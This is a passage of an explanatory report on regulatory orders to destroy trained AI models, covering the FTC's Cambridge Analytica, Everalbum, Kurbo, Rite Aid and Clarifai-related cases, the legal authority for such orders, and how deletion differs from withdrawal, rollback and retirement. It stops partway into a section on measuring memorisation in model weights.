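# Orders to Destroy Trained AI Models, and What They Teach About Rolling Back and Decommissioning Frontier Models

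## What a model destruction order is and where the power comes from

A model destruction order is a binding requirement to delete a trained AI model. It can come from a court, a regulator, or a settlement that a company signs to end a case. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, issued what most scholars treat as the first such order, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The legal scholar Christina Lee counted at least nine further FTC settlements with such a term by early 2025 in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), and regulators elsewhere have begun to use the remedy.

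American lawyers usually call a model destruction order "algorithmic disgorgement". Disgorgement ordinarily means that a wrongdoer hands over the profits of the wrong, and the FTC similarly argues that a company that collects data illegally should keep neither the data nor what it built from them. The name fits loosely, because disgorged profits normally go to somebody and nobody receives a deleted model. Hutson and Winters (2022) concede this in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, though they strongly favour the remedy. Other scholars prefer "model deletion" or "algorithmic destruction". The choice of term has legal consequences because in 2021 the Supreme Court took one form of disgorgement away from the FTC.

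### How data become a model

A company that sells face recognition might start with several million photographs, grouped by person, and a neural network. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are random at first, so the network is useless.

Training consists of small corrections. A program feeds the network two photographs of one woman and one photograph of somebody else. For each picture the network computes an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents the face. The woman's two embeddings ought to lie close together and the stranger's ought to lie far away. Where they don't, the program measures the error E and shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

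w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. The program repeats this millions of times with other photographs. Every so often it saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can return to it if training goes wrong.

Once the program has used a photograph to correct its weights, it no longer needs the photograph. The picture's contribution is spread thinly across the weights and mixed with the contributions of all the other pictures. If the company deletes its whole photo collection, the program can still recognise faces exactly as well as before, including those of people whose pictures the company never held.

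The company also keeps more than one set of weights. It may have fine-tuned the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as footage from airport cameras, which produces a second set of weights from the first. It may also have used distillation, in which a small model for phones (the student) learns to reproduce the embeddings that the large model (the teacher) computes. Even if the student trains only on lawful photographs, its skill can come from a teacher that was trained on unlawful ones. The company also stores an embedding for each person its customers want to recognise, and can compare it with a new face without keeping a photograph of that person.

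An order to delete "the data" may not affect any of this. The FTC used to accept that outcome. When it settled with the photo app Everalbum in 2021, Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained that commissioners had previously let violators keep technologies that drew much of their value from ill-gotten data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel of the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton quoted his remark in 2022.

### Cambridge Analytica

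The Cambridge Analytica case centred on the use of personal data to train a model. The *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Noah Phillips, sets out the undisputed facts. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, adapted a Facebook app for Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, which paid more than $500,000 for the project. The app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data, including the pages they had "liked". Kogan used the survey answers and the likes to train an algorithm that predicted personality traits from the likes alone.

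That let him score people who had never seen the survey. At the time, Facebook allowed older apps to collect data about a user's friends, so the app collected data on 250,000 to 270,000 American users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan and the company matched the scores with US voter records, and Cambridge Analytica used the results to profile voters and target advertising.

The deception that concerned the model was an on-screen assurance that the app would not download users' names or any other identifiable information. The app then collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads directly to a profile. Kogan and the company had added the assurance after half of the survey participants refused access.

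The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the Facebook data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from them "in whole or in part". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do so and thirty to confirm it under oath. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from them. A separate paragraph permanently barred it from disclosing, using, selling or benefiting from the same material.

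The words "in whole or in part" include any model that used the covered data, however little the data contributed. Later orders kept the phrase in a defined term, "affected work product", which means models or algorithms developed in whole or in part with the data at issue.

The order probably achieved little in practice. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the FTC commissioners voted 5–0 without hearing a defence. The model had also spread beyond the company. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded deletion, and both Kogan and the British affiliate certified that they had complied, but Phillips recorded that other people or firms still had the data, or models based on them. The order bound the company, its successors, and people who acted in concert with it and had notice. Kogan and the chief executive, Alexander Nix,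 accepted similar deletion duties in their own FTC settlements. Neither the order nor the settlements bound an independent outsider who had a copy of the algorithm.

### The orders from 2019 to 2026

The FTC entries below follow Lee, except for the description of X-Mode's "data products", which comes from the law firm Locke Lord (2024). South Korea's privacy regulator issued the order against Alipay. The 2026 entry is included for contrast because the FTC ordered no deletion, but a company outside the settlement deleted its models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

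| Year | Company | Alleged violation | What had to be deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Told Facebook users that its app took no identifiable data | The Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from them |
| 2021 | Everalbum (photo storage) | Misled users about face recognition on their photos | Face embeddings made without consent; affected work product |
| 2022 | WW and Kurbo (weight-loss app for children) | Collected children's data without proper parental notice and consent | Data still lacking consent; affected work product |
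| 2023 | Edmodo (online education) | Collected and used children's data without parental notice and consent | Improperly collected data; affected work product |
| 2023 | Ring (home cameras, owned by Amazon) | Advertised secure cameras while hundreds of staff and contractors could watch customers' videos | Recordings and face embeddings from before March 2018; affected work product |
| 2023 | Rite Aid (pharmacies) | Used face recognition without reasonable safeguards against harm | Photos and videos; data, models and algorithms derived from them |
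| 2024 | X-Mode (location data) | Collected data unlawfully | "Data products", including models and algorithms |
| 2024 | Cerebral (online mental health care) | Collected data unlawfully and disclosed them to third parties | The data and models derived from them |
| 2024 | Avast (antivirus software) | Collected data unlawfully and disclosed them to third parties | The data and models derived from them |
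| 2025 | Alipay (South Korea) | Received data on about 40 million KakaoPay users without their proper consent | A model that rated how likely a user was to run short of funds |
| 2026 | OkCupid and Match (dating) | Deceptive data practices | Nothing; Clarifai, which had received about 3 million photos, deleted them and the models it trained on them |

Ring's order names face embeddings separately from models, so the company could not keep them by arguing that a list of numbers is not an algorithm. Ring's parent company, Amazon, settled another case within weeks of Ring's, over its voice assistant Alexa. According to CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, that settlement covered children's data, geolocation data and voice recordings, but was not among the cases of full model deletion.

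Nearly all of these cases concern how a company obtained or handled data. In the Rite Aid case, however, the FTC objected to how the pharmacy chain used face recognition in its shops. Lee therefore separates data-based disgorgement, which targets a model because of its origin, from use-based disgorgement, which targets a model because of the harm it causes in use. She compares use-based disgorgement to a product recall.

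The run of federal orders to destroy models may be ending. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). The same day, the FTC released its OkCupid settlement, which Law360 noted required neither payment nor deletion. The agency had already set aside its 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (Hogan Lovells, 2025) interpreted that decision as a shift in the agency's approach to AI enforcement. In August 2026, TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over children's privacy, the same issue that had led to the orders against Kurbo and Edmodo to destroy their models. DW reported that the Justice Department specified no action beyond the payment.

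### The FTC's authority

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not mention models. The FTC can enforce it through its own administrative case, which ends in a cease-and-desist order, or by asking a federal court for an injunction under Section 13(b). Of the nine FTC destruction orders in the table, four were administrative (Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, X-Mode and Avast). Federal courts entered the other five, on terms the companies had accepted.

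Phillips relied on Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s and 1960s to justify going beyond an order to stop lying. They allow the commission to write an order broad enough to prevent similar illegal practices in future, which lawyers call fencing-in relief. He described the clause on algorithms in a single sentence and gave no separate reason for it. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter later based the authority on the power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", which Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* quotes. The two justifications can conflict, because fencing-in widens an order and tailoring narrows it. An order to destroy a face-recognition model trained wholly on deceptively obtained photographs satisfies both, but the tailoring test is much harder to satisfy for a large model if such photographs made up a tiny share of its training data.

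In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a district court had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Supreme Court reversed in April 2021, as Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) summarises. The Court reasoned that Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, and that an injunction "is not the same as an award of equitable monetary relief", in a passage the blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2021) quotes. The FTC can still seek money through Sections 5 and 19 of the Act, but it must first win an administrative order, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. Other statutes, such as the children's online privacy law, carry their own civil penalties.

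Courts can no longer order disgorgement of profits under Section 13(b), but Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that they can still order disgorgement of algorithms. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article in Jotwell, identifies two grounds for his argument. First, monetary disgorgement takes back what a company has already gained, while deletion governs what the company can do from now on. Second, deletion regulates conduct and transfers no money. On that reading, a destruction order is an ordinary injunction, even though it is called disgorgement. The argument also matters less for the commission's administrative orders, because they rest on Section 5 and the Court was interpreting Section 13(b).

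The reading is persuasive, though supporters of the remedy have made statements that help the other side. Slaughter expressly modelled it on the disgorgement of "ill-gotten monetary gains", in a 2021 speech that Hutson and Winters quote. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, praised it to CyberScoop because "the data and the models are where the money is". A company contesting an order could argue that the government is confiscating a gain without calculating its value. The FTC's reply would be strongest where the model continues to do harm, for instance by disclosing private information or reproducing its training images, and weakest where the only complaint is how the model was made.

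Kaminski suspects that commissioners were building a replacement for the monetary powers they had lost in *AMG*. The dates only partly support this, because the FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order seventeen months before that decision and announced the Everalbum settlement three months before it. *AMG* may still explain why the orders multiplied.

Courts have ruled on almost none of this. Cambridge Analytica defaulted, and every other FTC order in the table was a settlement. Gesser and colleagues point out that the agency can often get a company to agree to terms that a court might refuse to impose. Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy neural networks trained on unlawfully captured biometric data, then settled without that term. Also in 2022, the FTC raised the possibility of writing the remedy into a regulation. Anyone drafting an order can therefore borrow the wording of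 the FTC's orders but cannot cite them as precedent against a company that contests the remedy. The copyright statute's express provision for destroying articles used to make infringing copies, or the powers of European data protection authorities, may provide a firmer legal basis.

### Destroying, banning, withdrawing, rolling back and retiring

Suppose the face-recognition company trained its newest model on photographs it had no right to use. Destruction means erasing every copy of the weights so that nobody can run the model again. A ban on use lets the company keep the files but forbids it to run them or profit from them. A ban can expire, as with Rite Aid's five-year ban on face recognition, or a court can lift it, while destruction is final if the company carries it out. The Cambridge Analytica order imposed both. This is useful because the company still can't use a forgotten copy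 that turns up years after the deletion deadline.

The company might instead withdraw the model, which means ending access to it while the weights still exist. Customers lose the service, but the company's own engineers may still have access, and unless something else stops them, they can keep fine-tuning the model or distilling a student model from it. Drafters should use the word "withdraw" carefully in an order because the European Union's AI Act gives "withdrawal" and "recall" their own statutory meanings. Lee notes that some commentators believe the Act's withdrawal and recall powers extend to destruction.

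Rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier or safer version. This solves the face-recognition company's problem only if the company kept a checkpoint from before it trained on the unlawful photographs. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told CyberScoop that AI systems "are not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time", and that the company may have to train again. Even after a successful rollback, the newer weights remain in storage until somebody deletes them.

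Retiring or decommissioning a model means permanently ending its service, usually for commercial reasons and without any finding of wrongdoing. The company may archive the weights or destroy them, so a retirement announcement does not show whether the model still exists.

One case can call for several of these measures in turn. The company could immediately withdraw the disputed model, replace it with last year's version, keep the disputed weights as evidence under a ban on use while the case runs, and destroy them when it no longer has a duty to preserve them. The FTC allowed for such a delay in its first destruction order. Cambridge Analytica could keep material as long as a government agency or legal obligation required, and then had thirty days to swear that it had destroyed it.

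## How four deletion cases were written and carried out: Everalbum, Kurbo, Rite Aid and Clarifai

Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt when the FTC ordered it to destroy its algorithms, and it never replied. Everalbum, the next company to receive a destruction order, had lawyers, customers and a business it meant to continue. The FTC also published Everalbum's sworn compliance report, so outsiders can compare the wording of the order with what the company said it had done.

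### What Everalbum had built

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos on the company's servers. About 12 million people had installed it. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped a user's pictures by the faces in them, and switched it on for everyone. Friends first used publicly available face-recognition technology, but according to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company soon started to develop its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it compiled four training sets, combining millions of faces cropped from users' photos with faces from public datasets.

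Computer scripts chose which faces to use from users' photos. They rejected blurred, very small and duplicate images, and kept only people who appeared in a minimum number of Ever's tagged pictures. Users had applied these tags themselves, with labels such as "Jane" or "Mom", so they had already sorted the photos by person, as face-recognition training requires.

| Training set | Ever users whose faces the company left out | What happened to the resulting technology |
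|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | Nobody on grounds of location or consent | Everalbum discarded it after testing |
| April 2018 | Apparent residents of the United States or the European Union | Everalbum discarded it after testing |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union | Everalbum submitted it to a federal standards institute for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not agreed to face recognition in the app | It ran in Ever and in products sold to businesses under the name Paravision |

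MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* pointed out that Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric privacy laws. Those laws probably explain the gaps in the June 2018 set.

The model with commercial value dated from August 2019, and the Ever faces used to train it came only from the accounts of users who had agreed to a narrow use of facial recognition. In a pop-up, Everalbum had told them that Ever used facial recognition to create albums "of you and your friends" and asked whether they wanted that. It did not mention training a product that other companies would buy for security, access control and payments. About 300,000 users answered, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off.

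The FTC charged Everalbum with two deceptions. A help page had implied that face recognition stayed off until the user enabled it, but it was on for most users, and they could not turn it off. The company had also told users that deactivating an account would delete their photos, but until at least October 2019 it kept them indefinitely. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. The FTC did not charge the training itself as a violation, but its order covered every model the company had trained on users' faces.

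### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

The FTC issued its order against Everalbum on 7 May 2021. The text, attached to the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, covers work product developed with "Biometric Information" that the company had collected from users of the Ever app, a term that includes ordinary photographs of identifiable people. It covers models developed even "in part" with this information, so Everalbum could not keep a model on the grounds that it had also used public datasets.

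The definition also has no exception for consent, so it covers the August 2019 model, which the company had built only from the photos of users who had clicked "Yes". It covers the two abandoned models too, if anyone still had a copy.

Everalbum had 30 days, until 6 June 2021, to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days, until 5 August, to delete its affected work product and any face embeddings from users who had not by then expressly consented to their creation. The company could therefore keep embeddings by getting users' consent before the deadline, but it had to delete the affected models even if users consented.

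Everalbum's order has a separate clause for face embeddings, as Ring's order later did. It defines a face embedding as any data derived in whole or in part from an image of someone's face, and gives a numeric vector only as an example. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, worried that this definition would miss "probabilistic" embeddings, which represent a face as a spread of likely values instead of a single list of numbers. The FTC (2021) replied that the definition already included them. On the same reading, it would also include an age that the company had estimated from a photo.

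The clauses do not clearly require Everalbum to delete the four training sets. The 30-day clause covers only the photos of people who had asked to leave, so it does not reach faces cropped from anyone else's pictures. The embedding clause might, because a cropped face is data derived from an image of a face, but a company could reasonably object that a photograph is not an embedding. A drafter who wants training sets deleted should name them. In Everalbum's case, another clause reduced the risk. Before training any further face-recognition model on users' biometric information, the company had to tell them every purpose it would use the information for, separately from its privacy policy, and obtain their express consent. Products offered only outside the United States were exempt.

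The order does not define "delete" or mention backups. Everalbum had warned users in its privacy policy that "backed-up versions might exist after deletion".

For each of the three deletions, the company had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had deleted the material. The order did not require the company to list the models, count the copies or explain how it had erased them. The section on proving destruction covers how much such a statement proves.

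The order required Everalbum to tell the FTC more about material it kept than about material it deleted. The company could keep photos, embeddings or models if a government agency asked for them or if a law, a court order or the rules on preserving evidence required it. It then had to describe the material in detail, name the agency or obligation, and swear that it had deleted the material within 30 days after the obligation ended.

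The monitoring terms run for twenty years. The company had to file a sworn compliance report after one year and report any merger, sale or bankruptcy within 14 days. FTC staff could demand further sworn reports and records at ten days' notice, interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and pose as customers. The FTC could have used these powers to examine the deletion closely, but the order did not appoint an outside expert or require anyone to inspect a server. The company had to create compliance records for ten years but keep each one for only five, so it could throw away the records of an August 2021 deletion in August 2026, almost fifteen years before the order expires.

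The order did not require Everalbum to contact the customers who had bought technology made from users' photos. The FTC said the company had never given them the photos themselves. The order also has no clause on the technology Everalbum had submitted for federal testing in 2018. Like the Cambridge Analytica order, it would probably not have bound an outsider, such as a customer, who had an independent copy of the model.

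The deletion terms were the only direct sanction on the company. The FTC told the World Privacy Forum that it could not seek a fine, because Section 5 allows no civil penalty for a first offence.

### What Paravision reported a year later

Everalbum closed its Ever app on 30 September 2020, seven months before the order. It kept its face-recognition business and renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. At the World Privacy Forum's request, the FTC had agreed to publish the company's compliance report without waiting for freedom-of-information requests, citing public interest in the deletion.

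Doug Aley, the chief executive, swore to the report on 5 May 2022. In the report's only sentence on the deletion, Paravision stated that it had submitted timely written statements to the FTC confirming that it had deleted what the three clauses required. The attachment consists of about thirty signed receipts from employees who had been sent a copy of the order, and does not include the statements to the FTC.

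The report does not show how many models Paravision deleted, whether it still had the ones it abandoned in 2017 and 2018, how it erased the files, or whether any customer still ran an old version. The FTC may know more, since it received the original statements and could ask for records. The agency had promised the public only the compliance report, which met the terms of the order without these details.

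The report gives more detail about what replaced the old models. Paravision said it had not used data from Ever to train any of the technology it now sold. It said its images came from public datasets, from employees who had agreed in writing, and from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It also said its technology ranked among the best in the world in independent face recognition tests.

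If that is accurate, the order deprived the company of models built on Ever users' faces but left it able to compete with models built on other people's. The company lost whatever it had spent on the old models and had to pay for new images and training, though the report gives no figures. The company's assurance covers the images used in training, but not whether engineers fine-tuned or distilled a new model from an old one. Either would have made the new model affected work product, so Paravision's sworn confirmation implies that its engineers did neither, but the report includes no history of the new models that would let anyone check.

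Much of the order applied to a consumer business that no longer existed. Paravision responded to the consent clause by pointing out that it had offered nothing to consumers since the order began. With the app gone, it also had no obvious way or reason to ask former users for permission to keep their embeddings.

### Kurbo: an order to destroy models that may not have existed

Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Children recorded their food, exercise and weight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim that they were over 13. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of them later changed their birth dates in the app to show that they were younger, and kept their access. Parents who signed up a child saw the notice about data collection only if they clicked one link in a string of others.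 The company at first kept children's data indefinitely, and later for three years whether or not the child still used the app.

A federal court approved the Kurbo settlement on 3 March 2022. It imposed a $1.5 million penalty under the children's online privacy law and contained almost the same deletion terms as Everalbum's. Stewart, Scott and Pozza (2022) quote the clauses in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*. The companies had 30 days to destroy personal information from accounts for which they still lacked parental notice and consent, and 90 days, until 1 June 2022, to destroy affected work product and swear that they had done so. They also had to refrain from "using, or benefitting from" children's data without a parent's consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identified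 the settlement as the first children's privacy case to require algorithmic disgorgement.

The FTC's allegations concern sign-up, notice, consent and retention. The FTC did not allege that WW had a trained model, though it may have had one, since records of children's meals and weights could train a program that recommends diets or predicts who will stop using the app. The companies had to destroy "any" affected work product, so they could truthfully swear that they had complied even if they had none.

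The clause may still have been worth including, because it did not require the FTC to investigate which of WW's programs had used the data. Instead, the companies' officers would have to search before they could safely swear that they had complied. The drawback is that the public cannot tell whether the companies erased a model or searched and found none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) shows that the order demanded more detail elsewhere. WW and Kurbo had to describe how they had notified parents and state the number of accounts involved. Requiring them to state the number of models too, even if it was zero, would have settled whether any existed.

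The wording is also wider than the FTC's summary of it. The agency announced that the companies must destroy work product that used data "illegally collected" from children, but the definition covers models developed using personal information collected from children through Kurbo and does not include the words "illegally collected". Parents who consented late could therefore save their child's records but, on the face of the text, not a model trained on them. Everalbum's order made the same distinction between embeddings and models. A company that obtains consent after a violation may therefore still have to destroy its models.

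### Rite Aid: deletion as a remedy for harmful use

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It worked with two outside companies to create a database of "persons of interest", which held tens of thousands of images. Many were poor-quality pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. When the software matched a customer's face to one of these images, it alerted staff.

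The FTC alleged that thousands of the matches were wrong. The software sometimes matched customers with people enrolled because of an incident thousands of miles away, or flagged one person at dozens of shops across the country. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police, and accused some of theft in front of friends or family. False matches were more likely in shops in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before deploying it or asked either vendor whether anyone else had.

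The FTC filed its case against Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the FTC's *Decision*, a federal court entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and on 5 March the agency issued the detailed terms as a modification of a 2010 data-security order that it had accused the company of violating.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* first bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance in any shop, pharmacy or online store for five years. It then sets out several pages of conditions for any later use. Rite Aid would have to test the system before using it and every year afterwards, in a realistic shop setting, and measure whether errors vary with race, sex, age or disability. It would also have to tell people when it enrolled them in the database and investigate their complaints. It could not use the system at all without sound scientific evidence that the matches were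 likely to be accurate.

The deletion clause gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy all consumer photos and videos it had used or collected in running the system, and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". The word "data" covers embeddings without naming them, along with lists of matches and other derived datasets. The Everalbum order would have covered those lists and datasets only if they counted as face embeddings.

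This wording fits Everalbum, which trained models on its users' photos, better than it fits Rite Aid. Rite Aid appears to have used its vendors' software to compare customers with a database of suspects, and the FTC's account does not suggest that the vendors trained that software on Rite Aid's pictures. If they trained it on other people's faces, the software was not derived from the material the order covered. Rite Aid had to destroy the database, but the vendors could keep the model that had made the false matches and supply it to another retailer. Customers' protection came from the ban, which protected them only in Rite Aid's shops. An order aimed at a harmful model should identify the model itself, by name and version if possible, and bind the company that controls it.

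Rite Aid's order went further than Everalbum's on copies held by third parties. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify every third party, other than government bodies, that had received the photos, videos or anything derived from them. It had to send each one the FTC's complaint and order, explain that the FTC considered the use of the material unfair, tell it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid then had to forward its instructions and every reply to the FTC.

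A recipient that ignored the letter would not necessarily have broken any order, because the duty fell on Rite Aid, which fulfilled it by sending the request. The procedure still gives the FTC a list of who held the material and who refused to confirm its deletion. The exception for government bodies matters here because staff had called the police on customers. If a shop had given a customer's picture to the police, Rite Aid did not have to ask them to delete it.

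The FTC did demand independent proof elsewhere in the same document. Rite Aid had to hire an outside assessor, whom the FTC could reject, to examine its information security every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to identify the evidence behind each finding, state the hours each team member worked, and confirm that no finding rested primarily on "assertions or attestations" by management. For the deletion of photos and models, the order required only an attestation by management.

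#### The duties in bankruptcy

Rite Aid was already insolvent when it settled, and the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Its first bankruptcy lasted from October 2023 to September 2024, according to the Shop! Association's *Rite Aid Enters Bankruptcy Again*. It filed again on 5 May 2025, Bloomberg's *Rite Aid Files for Second Bankruptcy, Announces Job Cuts* (2025) reported. By then the chain had shrunk from 2,284 shops to about 1,245, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*, and all had closed by 6 October. CVS, Walgreens and other competitors bought pharmacy assets from more than 1,000 locations, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Bankrupt Rite Aid Closes Last of its Brick-and-Mortar Stores* (2025).

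If the order took effect when the FTC issued it, both deletion deadlines passed in spring 2024, during Rite Aid's first bankruptcy and a year before its second. The company would therefore have had time to delete the material while it still had staff and shops. Its sworn statement and the replies from third parties went to the FTC, and the order did not provide for their publication, so the outcome is not publicly known.

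The long-term duties lost most of their purpose. Rite Aid now has no shops and hardly any business left, although the ban lasts into 2029 and the order requires twenty years of security assessments. The order does bind Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", but competitors reportedly bought pharmacy assets, and no report of the sales mentions the face-recognition system. Good Morning America reported that after the closures the wind-down plan was still before the court, with objections from the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcies. If an old shop server turned out to hold part of the database, it is hard to see who at Rite Aid would find it. Short deadlines matter because the FTC could expect a failing company to carry out a 45-day duty, but could not count on the company existing for the five years of the ban or the twenty years of assessments.

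### Clarifai: deletion without an order

In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face-recognition start-up Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of user photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer, and Clarifai received nearly three million photos along with users' locations and demographic details. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that Clarifai paid nothing, that the companies signed no formal agreement, and that OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow the transfer.

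When *The New York Times* was about to report the story in 2019, executives prepared a statement that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC then investigated for years. It went to court over the investigation in May 2022, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. The parties filed a settlement on 30 March 2026.

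The only substantive clause in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas to misrepresent how they collect, use, share, protect or delete users' information, or what their privacy controls do. The clause applies only to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, although Match operates about forty-five dating platforms. The rest of the order, which is to last twenty years, covers receipts, a compliance report, records and monitoring. The Next Web, citing lawyers at Venable, noted that the companies do not have to set up a continuing privacy programme or notify anyone.

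The order does not require anyone to delete a photograph or a model, nor does it require Match to ask Clarifai to return or destroy the photos. Clarifai is not a party to the order, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the data anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and that no third party had received the data from it. The public knows what Clarifai said about the models only because Trahan's office disclosed it.

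These assurances are narrower than they may seem. Clarifai said that it had not shared the data, but it made no reported statement about sharing its models, which are what a face-recognition company's customers want. The phrase "models trained on the data" can also be read more narrowly than the FTC's usual definition, which covers models "developed in whole or in part using" the data. If Clarifai had trained a model on OkCupid photos in 2014 and then, in 2018, trained a copy of it further on photos it had licensed, it would have to destroy both under that definition. But a company could honestly say, reading the phrase in its own favor, that only the 2014 model had been trained on OkCupid's data.

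#### What the old models were still worth

Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so their value can only be estimated indirectly. Models from 2014 were probably worth very little as products by 2026. Everalbum compiled four training sets in two years and discarded the results of two of them almost at once, and by 2022 it had replaced even the model it sold. A company in a market where models are replaced this quickly would have little reason to offer customers a network more than eleven years old.

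The models would have been most valuable to Clarifai in the years just after the transfer, when it was a young company that still had to prove its technology. Deleting them in 2026 could not undo whatever they had contributed to its early products, customers and funding. Deletion would have hurt the company far more in 2015, or even in 2019, when the story became public.

The photographs had probably kept more of their value than the 2014 models. Engineers can still train new networks on old photographs, and these came with demographic details, which are useful for training the software Clarifai sells to estimate age, race and gender. The data deletion certified to the FTC may therefore have been a bigger loss to Clarifai than the model deletion it reported to Trahan's office. Any newer models descended from the 2014 ones would be worth even more, and it is unclear whether Clarifai deleted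 those.

The FTC could have gone further without imposing a fine or accusing Clarifai of anything. If it had copied the third-party clause from Rite Aid's order, Match would have had to send Clarifai the complaint, instruct it to delete the photos and everything derived from them, and forward Clarifai's reply to the FTC. Clarifai could have refused, but a reply would have had to address derived models in the FTC's words instead of its own. The FTC would have needed an order against Clarifai itself to compel deletion.

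### What each case reached and missed

| Case | Data | Embeddings | Models | Third parties | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had asked to leave; no clause named the training sets | All, unless the user consented | All those developed even partly with users' photos; the public report gives no number or method | No duty to contact customers or recall copies | None; sworn statements, with records open to the FTC |
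| Kurbo (2022) | Children's data that still lacked parental notice and consent | Not named | Any developed with the children's data; the FTC did not allege that one existed | None among the terms that Stewart and colleagues list | None among those terms; a sworn statement |
| Rite Aid (2024) | All consumer photos and videos from the system | Included as derived data | Those derived from the photos; probably not the vendors' own software | Duty to instruct recipients to delete, except government bodies | For information security only; a sworn statement for the deletion |
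| Clarifai (2026) | No duty in the Match order; Clarifai certified deletion to the FTC | Not mentioned in the reported assurances | No duty; Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had deleted those trained on the data | Clarifai said it had not shared the data; no reported statement on copies of models | None |

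## Deciding whether the weights contain the unlawful material

The FTC's orders did not require anyone to examine the contents of a model. Everalbum had to delete any model it had developed even partly with its users' photos, whether or not the weights still held any trace of them. In copyright and data protection cases, however, the outcome can depend on what the weights contain. A court can treat weights that contain a copy of a novel much like a pirated edition. If the weights contain only patterns learned from many novels, they may be lawful even if the developer broke the law during training.

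Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work affects everyone who holds them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that if a model contains a copy in the legal sense, creating the model is itself an infringement. So is copying the model, for example by downloading openly released weights to a company server, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text. The company could still plead fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying. If the model only assembles similar text when prompted, the text may infringe but the model probably does not. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented defendants in several of the leading American cases, including those against Meta and Anthropic. A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale.

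### How researchers measure memorisation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. Most passages in the training data shift those probabilities only slightly, but a few shift them so much that the model gives a high probability to each successive token of the passage. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when the model reproduces the passage in its output. If the model has no access to the internet or to a stored document, a long and distinctive passage in its output can only have come from its weights.

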